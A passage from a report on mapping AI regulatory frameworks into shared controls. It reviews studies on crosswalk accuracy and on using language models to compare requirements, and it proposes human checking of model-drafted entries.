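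Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026), in *UGAF-ITS*, split the same three frameworks much more finely, into 154 obligations, and merge these into 12 controls for AI in transport systems. They ask whether two obligations require the same action on the same thing, whether a single document would satisfy an assessor of either, and whether meeting one always means meeting the other. They also allow for pairs in which each obligation is stricter in a different way, like the hospital's and the bank's demands on Alder.

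Two obligations that fail the question about documents can still share a control, with separate documents attached. This is reasonable for a company organising its work, but a reader who sees only the 12 controls will miss the difference. The paper also gives data quality as its example of a control that needs several pieces of evidence, but covers it with a single report in the worked example.

Butt and colleagues calculate that a company could replace 37 documents with 20, a reduction of 46%. They tested this on four invented deployments and state that the results don't show readiness for a real audit. Their software found no broken links between obligations, controls and documents, but it didn't check whether the linked items existed. The catalogue cites sections A.15 and A.18 of the ISO standard's list of controls, which ends at A.10. Nobody has coded the obligations independently yet,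 although the researchers plan to have two practitioners code 30 of them, with a target kappa of 0.70.

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, avoid some of these problems by quoting public documents from more than a dozen AI companies. They looked for passages relevant to each safety measure in the Code's third draft, and for most measures they found passages from at least five companies. Readers can judge each match for themselves, which they can't do with the codes in the Singapore tables. But a passage shows only that a company has published something on the subject, and the researchers stress that their mapping doesn't indicate legal compliance.

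The final Code came out the same month as this mapping of the draft, so readers had to match the old measures to the new ones. Any detailed mapping will face this problem. Butt and colleagues admit that they haven't measured the effort needed to keep theirs up to date. Splitting the evidence demand into parts should reduce that effort somewhat. When the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems, for example, a mapper would have had to change the timing entries but could have left most of the others alone.

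It also helps to give every entry a date and every requirement a permanent label. *AppSec Core* (Farinha, 2026) follows this rule in a catalogue of software security work and never reuses a label. If IMDA had done the same when it revised AI Verify, the codes in the 2023 crosswalk would still refer to the same checks.

### How accurate automated mappings are

Software can compare thousands of requirements in the time a person takes to read one, so mapping should take much less work, but how far to trust the result depends on the method. Farinha used a program that linked passages from 31 security documents to items in his catalogue whenever their wording was similar enough. It produced 18,673 links. He checked a sample of 30 of these and another 30 from a mapping he had curated himself, and judged 63% of the first sample and 17% of the second to be wrong.

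With samples this small, the true error rate for the curated links could plausibly be from about 6% to 35%. Farinha was also checking his own work. Still, the gap is large, and he treats the automatic links only as candidates for review.

Language models compare requirements more accurately than text-similarity methods do. Wu and colleagues collected 101 pairs of American and European requirements for medicines and labelled each pair as agreeing, diverging or addressed by only one regulator. Two people labelled all the pairs and agreed on 90% of them, with a kappa of 0.85. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from 2025, labelled 84% correctly, at a total cost of about ten cents. A method based on shared words and simple conflict signals labelled 54% correctly.

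The word-based method failed mostly on pairs with similar wording but different demands. In one pair, both regulators used a "Mayo score" to select patients with a bowel disease, but one meant a modified version of the scale and the other meant the full version. AI frameworks also use similar wording for different demands. For example, an "independent assessment" can be of a model or of a company's paperwork.

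The test was easier than real mapping because the researchers had already paired requirements on the same topic and had excluded pairs written at different levels of detail. AI crosswalks contain many pairs with such differences, including the one that matches a whole NIST category with a check on data protection.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, which helped produce the crosswalk with the "No differences noted" column, has also tested language models on comparing policy documents. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) had five models compare a British research agenda with nine other documents on 15 kinds of safety activity, scoring each pair's similarity from 0 to 5. On the two pairs that three human experts also scored, the models differed from the experts by one to two points on average, enough to turn "partial overlap" into "nearly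 identical". The scores also varied substantially between models.

The experts mostly gave similar scores, but they had seen summaries and comparisons from the automated process before scoring, which may have made their answers more alike. Semitsu and colleagues recommend using the system to draft comparisons for people to review. Even a perfect similarity score would be of limited use for evidence, because it is the same in both directions.

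The models in both studies are well behind today's best, so a mapper starting now should expect fewer errors. But even small error rates add up, because each row in the method above has six parts that count towards a match. If a model gets each part right 84% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all six right in only 35% of rows (0.84⁶). At 99% accuracy per part, that rises to 94%.

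*AspisAI* (2026) describes one safeguard, in which a language model proposes links between standards, and fixed rules determine which links to accept. Running the model several times shows how stable the accepted links are. This takes little effort and helps find doubtful rows, though a model can make the same mistake every time.

A sensible division of labour would be for a model to draft every entry and quote the words that support it, and for two people to independently check every "yes" and a random sample of the rest. The "yes" entries take priority because a company would act on them without looking further. Even a perfect reading of both texts can't resolve the unsettled entries, because the texts don't show how an official will interpret "adequate". Someone still has to give a reviewer the file and see how they judge it.
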